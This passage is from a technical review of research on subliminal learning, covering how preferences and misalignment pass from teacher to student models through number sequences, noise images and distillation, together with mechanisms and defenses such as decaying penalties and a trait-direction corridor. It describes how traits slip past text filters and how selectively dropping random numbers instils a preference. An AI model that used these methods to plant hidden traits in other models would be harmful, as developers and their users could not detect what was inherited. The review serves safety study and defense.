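Average accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, which is chance, yet the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. Because the cosine is only 0.0075, the subtraction reduces each step's progress on imitation by less than 0.01%. Learning to read digits was therefore an unnecessary by-product of imitation in this network.

Removing the shared part would be a good defense, but calculating $t$ requires examples of the trait, and a developer worried about unknown traits doesn't have them.

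*Liminal Training* (Yanagisawa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that needs no such examples. In Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the researchers found that students acquired the trait in a burst during the first 10 to 20 training steps. They reduced the transfer by adding a penalty, strong at first and then fading to zero, for departing from the original model's probabilities. Kitkana and Arora report that the same method mainly delayed the transfer in the digit classifier. Learning slowed while the penalty was strong and sped up as it faded, and the student still reached 49% accuracy.

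### Why extra outputs and noise work so well

The theorem describes changes in weights, but the digit test measures outputs. Li and colleagues connect the two in a simplified case where the teacher takes one training step on one digit image and the student takes one on one noise image. They use a kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one input changes the outputs for another.

The teacher's step on the digit image also changes its extra outputs on the noise image. When the student matches those outputs, its own step changes its digit scores on the original image. If $M^\top$ describes the first effect, $M$ describes the second, because the two networks start with the same weights. The student's digit scores change by

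$$\Delta z \approx \eta\, \eta_T\, M M^\top e$$

where $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate and $e$ is the correction in the teacher's training, which raises the score of the right digit and lowers the others. The inner product of $e$ with $MM^\top e$ is $\lVert M^\top e \rVert^2$, again a sum of squares. A matrix that can never give a negative result in this calculation is called positive semi-definite. The student's scores therefore shift toward the correct answer or stay put, even though the student has seen neither the image nor its label. If the two networks start from different weights, the two matrices no longer mirror each other and the guarantee disappears.

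The weights leading into the extra outputs are a bottleneck in the middle of this chain. With three extra outputs, one noise image can pass on at most three independent directions of change from the hidden layer. In the forum post *zroe1's shortform*, zroe1 reports a similar pattern, in which the number of prominent new directions in a student's last hidden layer roughly equaled the number of extra outputs, but calls the post's ideas speculative. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the student's accuracy rose steeply as they added outputs and leveled off between five and ten. Even without a bottleneck, it reached only about 83%, below the teacher's 96%.

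Using more noise images can compensate for a narrow bottleneck. Brockers and colleagues reached 83% accuracy with a single extra output by using far more noise images, probably because the limit applies to each image separately and different images activate different hidden units. Adding outputs to make up for having few images helped less. With only 1,000 noise images per pass, accuracy stayed at or below about 29% however many outputs they added.

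Li and colleagues also found that noise worked better than real digit images, even though the student was tested on real digits. They argue that real images resemble one another and use only part of what the hidden layer can represent. Noise varies in every pixel, so it reveals more of what the teacher's training changed, while a constant gray image reveals very little. The best inputs also depend on the network. Brockers and colleagues had to use smooth, cloud-like noise for convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, because independent random pixels did not activate them reliably.

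To test whether this carries over to language models, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a prompt about loving cats and collected its answers to three kinds of request. Students trained on its number sequences named cats 91% of the time, up from 3% before training. The rate was 63% for students trained on its short replies to random words and 34% for those trained on its answers to medical questions. This order fits the theory, but the medical set used only 30 different questions for 10,000 training examples, so repetition could explain its weaker transfer just as well as the subject matter could.

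A language model has no separate extra outputs, because the tokens used in training and the tokens that reveal a trait come from the same vocabulary. Li and colleagues argue that this removes the bottleneck, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens or more is much larger than a typical hidden layer. Their argument treats the output weights as random, but in trained models they are not. Madl finds that the weights for related words point in similar directions.

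Li and colleagues tested this more directly by training students to match only some of the 3,584 numbers in the teacher's last hidden layer. Matching just a few can be enough to pass on a trait. Students that matched two to five of these numbers named cats 50% to 63% of the time, while students that matched just one did so about 6% of the time.

### Where the guarantee ends

After its first step, the student no longer has the weights from which the teacher started, so the proof does not apply to later steps. Li and colleagues split each later change into a part that still helps and two kinds of disturbance, one from changes in the network's sensitivities during training and the other from the teacher's training on other images. They argue that the disturbances average out while the helpful part accumulates. The digit experiments are consistent with this, but it is an unproven assumption about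 typical training.

The approximation $JD$ also assumes that the teacher has shifted only a little from its starting point, so it gets worse as the teacher trains for longer. Madl compared the student's actual first step with the step the approximation predicts, and the cosine between them fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher's shift grew. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that as they raised the teacher's learning rate, their students at first read digits better, because the teacher had learned more, and then worse, because the teacher had moved too far.

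The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while most experiments use Adam. Adam's first step is about the same size for every weight, which can reverse the result. In the two-weight model, suppose the teacher's shift is $(1, -2)$ and the input is $(3, 1)$. Plain gradient descent moves the student along $(3, 1)$, which has an inner product of 1 with the shift. Adam moves it along $(1, 1)$, which has an inner product of −1.

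Blank and colleagues saw transfer only with Adam, which the theorem does not cover, so the theorem alone cannot explain why their Adam-trained students changed. The lack of visible transfer with plain gradient descent does not contradict the theorem, because the guaranteed effect may be too small to notice.

The theorem also doesn't cover most of the teachers in that literature because they use a system prompt and have exactly the same weights as the student, which makes $D$ zero. Blank and colleagues found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, which is a constant added inside the network. Adding a constant resembles a small change in the weights, so a similar argument may apply, but the original proof does not include this case.

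*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) notes that transfer is expected when the student learns from all the teacher's probabilities, but is more puzzling when it learns only from the tokens the teacher sampled. Part of the explanation is that a large sample of tokens approximates the full probabilities. A single token may push the student the wrong way, but these errors cancel out over many tokens. Filtering weakens this argument because the remaining answers no longer follow the teacher's probabilities exactly.

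In experiments, full probabilities transfer a trait more efficiently than text does. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, students acquired more misalignment from a teacher's full probabilities than from its text. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation transferred animal preferences in fewer training steps than number sequences did. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts. Some of this advantage arises simply because the full probabilities include those for the animal's name.

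The theorem also does not show how much of a trait will pass. For the digit classifier, Madl found that the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's total shift was a good predictor, and researchers can calculate it before training the student. Across 54 kinds of noise, the ranking by this cosine almost matched the ranking by final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.95. The size of the first step was not a useful predictor. Madl had expected noise made of fine detail to transfer little, but the cosine implied an accuracy of 82%, and the student reached 83%. The cosine was not a reliable test for traits in language models.

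A student can also acquire almost none of a teacher's trait, even when both start from the same network. Zhang and Chen trained a base network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then made a teacher from it by swapping the labels for trousers and sandals. The student started from the same base and learned to match the teacher's ten digit outputs on real digits. A narrow student network with four hidden units made the clothing error at 41% of the teacher's rate, with wide variation between runs. Wider networks of the same type made it less often, and convolutional networks almost never did. Zhang and Chen calculated that about 45% of the relevant shift in the teacher's weights was visible in its digit outputs for the narrow network, and practically none for the convolutional ones.

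## What in the data and in the network carries the trait?

Training on the teacher's text makes the student more like the teacher whatever the text is about, but only if the text differs somehow from what the student would have written before that training. A reader cannot see this difference in a list of numbers. Researchers have tried to find where in the text it lies and what it changes inside the student.

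### Numbers tied to animals

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that some words and numbers are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. Their reason lies in the last step of a language model's calculation. The network ends with a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers and scores each token $t$ by the inner product $u_t \cdot h$, where $u_t$ is a fixed output vector for that token. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, too many for all the output vectors to be at right angles. Suppose a prompt about owls moves $h$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ along $u_{\text{owl}}$. The score of "087" then changes by

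$$\Delta z_{087} = \epsilon\, u_{087} \cdot u_{\text{owl}}$$

which is positive if the two vectors point partly the same way. The teacher would write 087 slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to answer "owl".

Zur and colleagues found such numbers by telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love an animal, asking for its favorite, and looking for numbers whose probability rose along with the animal's. When they instead told the model to love the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for 7. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins but failed for bulls, dogs and lions. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the data from the teacher that loved that animal.

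Later work mostly counts against this explanation. In the shuffling experiment, the shuffled data contained just as many 087s but passed on much less of the trait. Blank and colleagues describe a more direct test by Schrodi and colleagues, in which students trained only on tokens not entangled with the animal still acquired the preference.

Zur and colleagues tried a defense, with mixed results. Entangled numbers are usually improbable, so they had GPT-4.1 nano write its lists using only tokens with a probability above 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. This drop is weak evidence for entanglement because the rule removes every unlikely token, entangled or not. Something else must also explain the remaining 28%.

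The geometric explanation is also doubtful. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a very large number of nearly perpendicular vectors, so a large vocabulary does not force any particular pair to overlap much. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured the similarity between the output vectors of 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in Llama 3.1. This similarity had a correlation of only 0.19 with how strongly a prompt about the number favored the animal, and 0.11 in the 70-billion-weight version.

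Velmurugan also copied the internal state from one number prompt into another halfway through the network. The larger model's answer mostly followed the copied state, so in that model the link between number and animal forms well before the output vectors are used. These experiments involved no training, so they test the proposed link but not the transfer itself.

Some models, such as Qwen models, have no token for 087 because they split numbers into digits. When Velmurugan scored whole digit sequences in two small Qwen3 models, the positive association disappeared. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, which Zur and colleagues used for their prompts, splits even two-digit numbers. One overlapping pair of output vectors therefore cannot explain the effect of "23" on "cat" in that model, though the effect may well be real.

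### Positions where teachers disagree

Schrodi and colleagues looked at positions in the text instead of particular numbers. Given the same unfinished list, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would produce the same next token at most positions, such as the comma after a number. At a few positions, one would produce 4 and the other 7, and Schrodi and colleagues call these divergence tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the trait, and that leaving those tokens out of the loss weakened the transfer.

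Whether a number is a divergence token depends on the text before it, not just on the number itself, because the teachers' predictions depend on that text. A 7 can be a divergence token in one list and an ordinary number in another. This would explain why shuffling the numbers weakens the trait's transfer so much, since it changes the text before each number.

Liu and colleagues measured how unevenly the signal is distributed. For a request $p$ and an answer $r$, they define a preference gap:

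$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid \text{biased prompt},\, p) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt},\, p)$$

The second term is an average over several neutral prompts. The gap is a sum over tokens. If the owl prompt raises the probability of a 7 from 20% to 30%, that token contributes $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A comma that is certain under both prompts contributes nothing.

In number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B, the five largest per-token terms by absolute value made up 71% of the total for a malicious teacher and 67% for an owl-loving one. Similar sequences in the same study averaged about 39 tokens, so roughly an eighth of the text carried most of the signal. This concentration fits Schrodi and colleagues' finding, but it does not explain why learning to choose a particular number should change a model's answer about animals.

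### A direction inside the network

A language model holds a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Blank and colleagues propose that the cat prompt, like a steering vector, adds one fixed vector to this stream. In their account, training on the teacher's numbers then gives the student nearly the same vector.

To obtain the teacher vector, they ran the original model on requests for numbers, once with the cat prompt and once with a neutral prompt, and averaged the difference:

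$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request and $h$ is the residual stream at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The student vector is the change due to training, with the neutral prompt in both runs:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

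The cosine similarity between the two vectors, averaged over all layers, rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For a control student trained on ordinary numbers, it stayed at about 0.1.

A similar direction could still be a side effect, so the researchers added each vector to models without the trait and removed it from models with the trait.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of removing it |
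|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector | With no prompt, the steered model wrote numbers that passed on the preference | The prompted teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference |
| Student vector | The original model named the animal much more often | The student lost more than half of its preference |

The same pattern held when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text, and mostly held for a teacher fine-tuned to prefer cats. In that case, adding the student vector to the original model reproduced 58% of the student's preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%.

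The student learns the vector because the vector helps predict the numbers. On the cat-loving teacher's lists, the original model had an average loss of 0.727 per token. Restoring the cat prompt lowered the loss by 0.141. Adding the teacher vector at the assistant marker, without the cat prompt, lowered it by 0.045, about a third as much.

A vector that represents cats makes a network more likely to mention cats, and it also changes which digits the network chooses, in ways specific to that network. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes in the digits. The student can reproduce those changes by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Blank and colleagues found that students acquire even random vectors in this way, but these students show no recognizable trait because a random vector doesn't represent anything.

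This account predicts which traits will transfer. If adding the teacher vector to the original model does not make it name the animal, a student that learns the vector should not name it either. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and the effect of steering had a rank correlation of 0.752 with the student's final preference. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the preference appeared in the student only after ten passes through the data instead of the usual two.

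The account also explains why traits rarely pass between different models. Qwen and Olmo may both have a direction for cats, but there is no reason to expect the two directions to affect digits in the same way. Blank and colleagues tested whether adding a model's own trait vectors helped it predict another model's text. Olmo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder for Olmo to predict. Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think share a base model, and each one's vectors helped it predict the other's text.

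A single vector does not fully explain how the trait is carried. In Qwen, adding the student vector did not restore the student's full preference for cats. The digit classifier also seems to work differently. Blank and colleagues trained a student classifier by adjusting only the constants added inside the network, which is the kind of change a steering vector makes. Its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected by chance.

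### Is one vector enough for a prompted teacher?

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reached a different conclusion about prompted teachers. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they prompted some teachers and steered others with a vector added at a single layer. In students of the steered teachers, the adapter's effect on the residual stream closely matched the vector, with a peak at that layer. Students of the prompted teachers showed no such match, although they acquired the preference at least as well.

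Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of vector, since a student could match one group's vector and not the other's. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs by comparing requests such as "Tell me about" a given animal with the average over 55 animals. Blank and colleagues measured what the cat prompt changes just before the model writes numbers.

Another of Hadley and Gultepe's results does not depend on that choice. They froze the student's weights and trained only a single added vector on the numbers. This vector produced a stronger preference than a full adapter did when the numbers came from a steered teacher, but it failed when they came from a prompted teacher.

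A prompt changes every layer, but Hadley and Gultepe trained their vector at only one. Blank and colleagues added the student vector at every layer in the corresponding Qwen tests. One direction may therefore capture much of a prompt's effect, but that effect may be spread across too many layers for a change at one layer to reproduce it. The two groups also studied different models, so the obvious next step is to apply both procedures to the same students.

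### How weak signals add up

Liu and colleagues studied trait-direction drift, their term for how a student moves along a trait direction during training. They first proved that a biased teacher's answers favor the bias on average. If the answers come from the biased distribution, the expected preference gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the biased and neutral distributions. This standard measure of difference is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, though a single answer can have a negative gap.

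Each answer has only a slight and unreliable effect. Across 1,000 answers, the gap correlated at 0.05 to 0.27 with how far one training step on that answer moved the student. The researchers then sorted the answers into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far its student moved. Averages usually correlate more strongly than single cases, which explains some of the difference, but the result is consistent with small effects that add up over many answers.

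Selecting from a cat-loving teacher's output was also enough to give students some preference for owls. Liu and colleagues divided number sequences from the teacher, a Qwen model, into six groups of 10,000, ranked by how much more likely a prompt about owls would have made them. Students trained on the top two groups named owls about 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on the other four.

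Selecting data this way did not make the trait transfer between different models. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma students each score 40,000 sequences from an owl-loving teacher, then trained each student on the 10,000 with the largest gaps. Students named owls 7% to 29% of the time when the teacher came from the same model, and at most about 2% of the time when it came from another. Some students with a teacher from another model shifted toward owls early in training, but the shift did not continue.

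Liu and colleagues also use the drift to limit transfer. Every five training steps, they score a fixed set of questions and answers to estimate $\delta$, the distance the student has moved along the trait direction. They then add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left[\max(0,\ \delta-\tau)^2 + \max(0,\ -\tau-\delta)^2\right]$$

The penalty applies only when $\delta$ is outside the "corridor" between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

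In Qwen, the corridor reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% without making the student worse at its number task. It also reduced the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%. The more usual approach, which penalizes every departure from the original model's probabilities, lowered task accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it suppressed malicious answers equally well. The corridor did lower Llama students' accuracy by about 4 points in the animal experiments. Its main limitation is that the developer must already know which trait to look for.

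### A preference from random numbers

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced similar effects without a teacher. Their program answered about 20,000 requests to continue a list by drawing random numbers from 0 to 999. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on these lists and then estimated, for each number in the answers, whether training on it pushed the model toward naming elephants or other animals.

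They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists but left 27% of the numbers out of the loss, choosing those that pushed hardest against elephants. These numbers stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. After training, the model named elephants 80% of the time, up from 17%. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54%, but the rates for snakes and dragons reached only 6% to 8%. Leaving out numbers at random had almost no effect, and leaving out the numbers that favored elephants reduced the elephant rate to about zero.

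Long and Paulo are unsure why this works, but the gradient argument may explain it. Each random number pushes the model slightly toward or away from elephants. These pushes roughly cancel over the whole dataset, so removing many of the numbers that push one way leaves a net push the other way. If so, a biased teacher is only one way to produce an unbalanced set of numbers.

The balance depends on the student's weights. The most effective numbers differed between models, even between models trained the same way except for the random seed or data order. These numbers also seem to change during training. When Long and Paulo calculated the scores from the original model instead of the trained one, the elephant rate reached only about 25% to 28%.

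The influence was spread across many tokens rather than confined to a few special ones. When the researchers ranked the numbers and left out one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50%. This does not contradict the findings on divergence tokens, because a prompt may change a teacher's choices at only a few positions, whereas this experiment had no teacher and every number was equally random.

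The method worked best in models that store multi-digit numbers as single tokens. That gives some support to a weaker form of entanglement, in which training on a number can affect an animal's probability even if their output vectors barely overlap.

### Accidental links and related traits

A link between numbers and cats could reflect something the model learned, such as a cat's nine lives, or be an accident of the model's weights. To find out which, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise would mask learned associations but add more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

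This is evidence for accidental links, but only from one version of the experiment. Noise might have strengthened transfer in another way, for example by making the student's preferences easier to change. Hadley and Gultepe caution that accidental structure may not drive transfer in models without added noise.

They also suggest that the teacher behaves much like a random network, so prompts about similar animals, such as tigers and lions, need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results are evidence against this suggestion. They gave each teacher one of 30 traits from a category, such as colors, cities or animals, and measured how each student's probability changed for all 30. In all 30 experimental conditions, covering five models and several kinds of data, transfer was stronger between related traits than between unrelated ones.

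Sometimes a related trait gained more than the teacher's own. After a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred vermilion, its log-probability for "red" rose by 10.89, but for "vermilion" by only 0.16. A test that measured only vermilion would have missed nearly all of the change. Across all the experiments, another answer gained more than the teacher's trait in 75% of cases. With 30 possible answers, this would happen about 97% of the time by chance, so the transfer is partly specific to the teacher's trait.

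Even if the link between a trait and the data is accidental, similar traits can affect the data in similar ways. If the prompts for tigers and lions add similar vectors to the residual stream, they will tend to change the model's digits similarly, even though the digits have nothing to do with big cats. Zhao and Zhong's comparison of possible signals fits this idea. The effect of adding a teacher's prompt vector to the student had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.81 with the pattern of transfer between traits, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for measures based on entangled numbers.

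Vectors also helped predict what happened when a prompt named two favorite colors. When the colors had opposed vectors, one gained and the other lost relative to a control student in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the vectors were similar.

### Which explanations compete

Divergence tokens, steering vectors and drift can all describe the same process. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's residual stream, which changes the next token at a few positions. When the student trains on those tokens, the gradient pushes its own residual stream slightly in the same direction. Blank and colleagues measured this push directly and found it small but consistent. Over thousands of examples, it adds up to the student vector. Nief and colleagues' finding about the word "Qwen" shows where in the input an adapter can introduce the shift.

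Only the original version of token entanglement competes with this picture. It holds that overlapping output vectors make certain numbers more frequent and that those frequencies carry the trait. The shuffling experiment and the tests without entangled tokens are strong evidence against it. Blank and colleagues disagree with Hadley and Gultepe about whether a student learns a single direction or a different change at every layer from a prompted teacher, and the question is still unresolved. Neither description applies to the digit classifier, for which the gradient argument is still the best explanation.

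## Must teacher and student share a starting point?

In 2025 the usual answer was yes, because Cloud's team had not seen reliable transfer between different base models. In *Subliminal Learning*, a forum post by the team, for example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of that model but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, but in a post on Anthropic's alignment blog the team suggested that both probably came from the same checkpoint. The theorem also supported this answer, and in mid-2026 Blank and colleagues still treated the failure of transfer between different models as a fact to explain.

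The evidence that teacher and student must share a starting point was weaker than it looked. The theorem shows that a shared start is enough to push the student toward the trait, but not that it is necessary. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 differ in their initial weights, training data, size, architecture and tokenizer (the rule for splitting text into tokens), so a failure to pass a trait between them cannot show which difference mattered.

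### Changing one thing at a time

Tang and colleagues separated these differences by using families of small base models with public training histories. They used the versions of Pythia-160M, which vary in initial weights and data order, and OLMo models with about a billion weights, pretrained on three different text collections.

A base model completes text instead of answering questions, so the researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 openings such as "My favorite animal is the", each followed by the chosen animal. The teacher then wrote number sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 of them through a low-rank adapter. The researchers measured the probability that the student would complete similar openings with the animal's name. They then subtracted the same probability for a control student trained on numbers that the teacher's base model generated before fine-tuning.

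Tang and colleagues found that three public Pythia versions, which were supposed to start from different random weights, had weights identical to those of the original Pythia-160M after the first training step, so the team had to pretrain replacements.

Transfer between different models might appear only with certain teachers and training settings, and an average could hide it. The researchers therefore counted "exceedances", students that gave an animal a higher probability than every control for the same animal and pair of base models. For each animal and pair, they usually trained students of ten teachers with 30 to 56 combinations of settings, plus one control per combination.

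A few students will pass this test by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers chose the control at random from the students trained with the same settings, recounted the passes, and repeated this 20,000 times. In 95% of these shuffles, at most 2% to 6% of the runs passed, depending on the condition, which is much lower than the real pass rates.

| Teacher and student | Exceedances, share of runs | Median gain among exceedances (points) | Largest gain (points) |
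|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different texts | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same texts | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
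| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Different size (Pythia, 160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred in every row, so none of these shared properties is necessary, but it was often slight. The median gains exclude students that failed to beat the controls. When initial weights and data order both differed, a fifth of students beat the controls, and their median gain was 0.8 points. The untrained Pythia models assign these animals probabilities of about 0.1% to 1.2%, so a gain of that size may double the preference and still be hard to notice. The largest gain in that row was 61.1 points, for dogs. The largest among cats, lions and pigs was 12.1 points.

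### Which shared property helps most?

In matched comparisons of Pythia models, sharing random initial weights raised the gain for dogs by about 7 to 8 points, averaged over all students, successful or not. Sharing only the data order gave no detectable benefit over sharing neither.

Students with the teacher's own base model gained 38 points more for dogs than students that shared only its random initial weights. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the relevant starting point is the set of weights the teacher had when it began to acquire the trait. For these teachers, that is the finished base model. Two models that start pretraining from the same random weights but are trained on the texts in a different order no longer share that starting point.

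Even repeating pretraining with the same setup does not recreate the same starting point. The team pretrained Pythia-160M again with the same initial weights, data order and version of the training software, but on eight processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which numbers are added, and the tiny rounding differences can accumulate. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained on the data in different orders.

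In the OLMo models, shared texts mattered at least as much as shared initial weights. Exceedances occurred in 48% of runs with shared texts and 37% of runs with shared initial weights. But Tang and colleagues had only three pairs of models with shared texts, and the three conditions with some mismatch did not differ significantly from one another. The safer reading is that shared initial weights gave these models no detectable advantage.

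The strongest results between different Pythia models often appeared only after long training on the numbers, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Training barely harmed the OLMo students, so this damage cannot explain all of the transfer between models. But the strongest Pythia results may not occur in students a developer would want to use.

### Good teachers and good students

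Transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. The OLMo model pretrained on the C4 dataset passed its preference to the other two relatively well, while the model pretrained on the Dolma dataset acquired preferences relatively well from both. Tang and colleagues looked for the cause of this asymmetry in pretraining by making teachers and students from checkpoints saved at different times.

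When teacher and student came from the same Pythia checkpoint, transfer through numbers stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply. Fine-tuning had made even the early teachers name the animal almost every time, so a missing preference doesn't explain the weak transfer. To see whether the teacher or the student was limiting transfer, the researchers paired every checkpoint with every other. The numbers from a teacher made at step 85,000 of 143,000 affected students from later checkpoints more than a student from step 85,000 itself, so at that step the student was limiting transfer more than the teacher was.

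A simple product describes most of the pattern:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

Here $M_{ts}$ is the gain of a student from checkpoint $s$ with a teacher from checkpoint $t$, $a_t$ is checkpoint $t$'s strength as a teacher, and $b_s$ is checkpoint $s$'s responsiveness as a student. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early checkpoint has $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, and a late one has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$. The early teacher would raise the late student's preference by $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, while the late teacher would raise the early student's by $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. The product $a_t b_s$ accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation across thirteen sets of Pythia experiments. With a correction for checkpoints that are close together, it also worked in three of four OLMo pretraining runs.

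On-policy distillation showed the same order of development, much earlier in pretraining. In all 33 sets of experiments, teachers made at step 2,000 passed a preference for bears to students from later steps. Teachers from later steps had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000.

If a model doesn't pick up a trait from its own outputs, that is therefore only weak evidence that the outputs are harmless. The model may be a poor student but a good teacher, so the same data could still affect another model. How well a model taught or learned also varied with the animal preference being tested and with the other model in the pair.

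### How much do number frequencies carry?

The shuffling experiments in larger chat models had suggested that the frequencies of particular numbers carry little of a trait, but Tang and colleagues found a different result in Pythia. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers. They then took lists written by the base model, which had no preference, and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new numbers were unrelated to the request or to one another.

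Across four animals and three versions of Pythia, these artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. For elephants in four OLMo models, they kept 5% to 36%. Transfer depended on the particular numbers in the lists. When the researchers gave the same set of frequencies to different numbers of the same length, transfer fell close to the control level in five of six comparisons.

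The high Pythia figures partly reflect unusual teachers. Fine-tuning had probably taught them to stop after one word, so their answers averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers, compared with about ten in an artificial list. For dogs in the original Pythia-160M, the artificial lists kept 62% of the transfer at full length and 29% when cut to one number each. With twelve other teachers that wrote longer answers, the full artificial lists kept only 11%. Frequencies can carry a preference, but these results do not overturn the finding that context matters when a teacher writes ordinary lists.

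In the OLMo results, the preference still passed between different models, even though simple frequencies carried less of it. This gives little support to the idea that another model picks up simple frequencies more easily than patterns that depend on context.

### On-policy distillation between different models

With on-policy distillation, the advantage of sharing a base model disappeared. Tang and colleagues trained the teachers to prefer an animal using about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned its popularity in passing. Students then continued ordinary text, and the loss covered every token in the vocabulary. Every Pythia student's preference for the animal rose more than its control's, whether or not the student shared initial weights or data order with the teacher. Students built on the same model as their teacher had no consistent lead.

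The preference for bears also passed between models of different sizes and families, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student's preference for bears increased more than it did with a teacher that shared the student's base model. The difference was about 30 points when a billion-weight OLMo model from the chip company AMD taught two of the Pythia models.

Much of this may be ordinary imitation. The researchers removed continuations that mentioned animals, but the teacher's probabilities still included one for "bear" at every position, and the student trained on it. In another test, they removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss and used only the teacher's ten most likely remaining tokens. Transfer from Pythia-160M to a copy of itself then fell steeply but did not vanish, while transfer to Pythia-410M almost disappeared.

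The on-policy results are strong evidence that preferences pass between models when developers filter only the text, but weaker evidence that a student built on a different model from its teacher can learn the trait from unrelated tokens. The method also needs tokenizers that agree on most tokens, because it compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's one token at a time.

### Matching output layers

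In the digit classifier, a trait can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting point. Brockers and colleagues explain this through the two sets of output weights applied to the last hidden layer, $\Omega_A$ for the extra outputs and $\Omega_C$ for the digits.

Let $z_T$ be the values in the teacher's last hidden layer for some image, and $z_S$ the student's. The student trains until

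$$\Omega_A z_S \approx \Omega_A z_T$$

If both networks use the same $\Omega_A$, the easiest way to satisfy this condition over many images is to make $z_S$ resemble $z_T$. The student's digit scores are $\Omega_C z_S$, so if its $\Omega_C$ also resembles the teacher's, it will classify digits much as the teacher does. This argument doesn't require the earlier layers to start from the same weights.

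The researchers tested the argument by giving parts of the student new random weights before training. New weights in one or both hidden layers made learning less efficient, but the student still learned to read digits if it had enough extra outputs. New weights in $\Omega_A$ strongly suppressed the effect. New weights in $\Omega_C$ left the student at chance no matter how many extra outputs it had, because training on noise never adjusts those weights. This would explain why Li and colleagues' students stayed at chance when they started from different random weights from the teacher's, since their output weights presumably differed too.

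Transfer still occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or when it was a convolutional network of similar size. A student that was much too narrow could not match the teacher's outputs, and one that was much too wide fitted the noise images without learning what the teacher had learned.

In this classifier, identical initial weights are not necessary for the student to succeed, and they are not sufficient either. When the researchers made the last hidden layer very wide in both networks, the student's accuracy first improved and then collapsed, even though teacher and student had started from the same weights. This happened mainly because the student's $\Omega_A$ drifted away from the teacher's during training.

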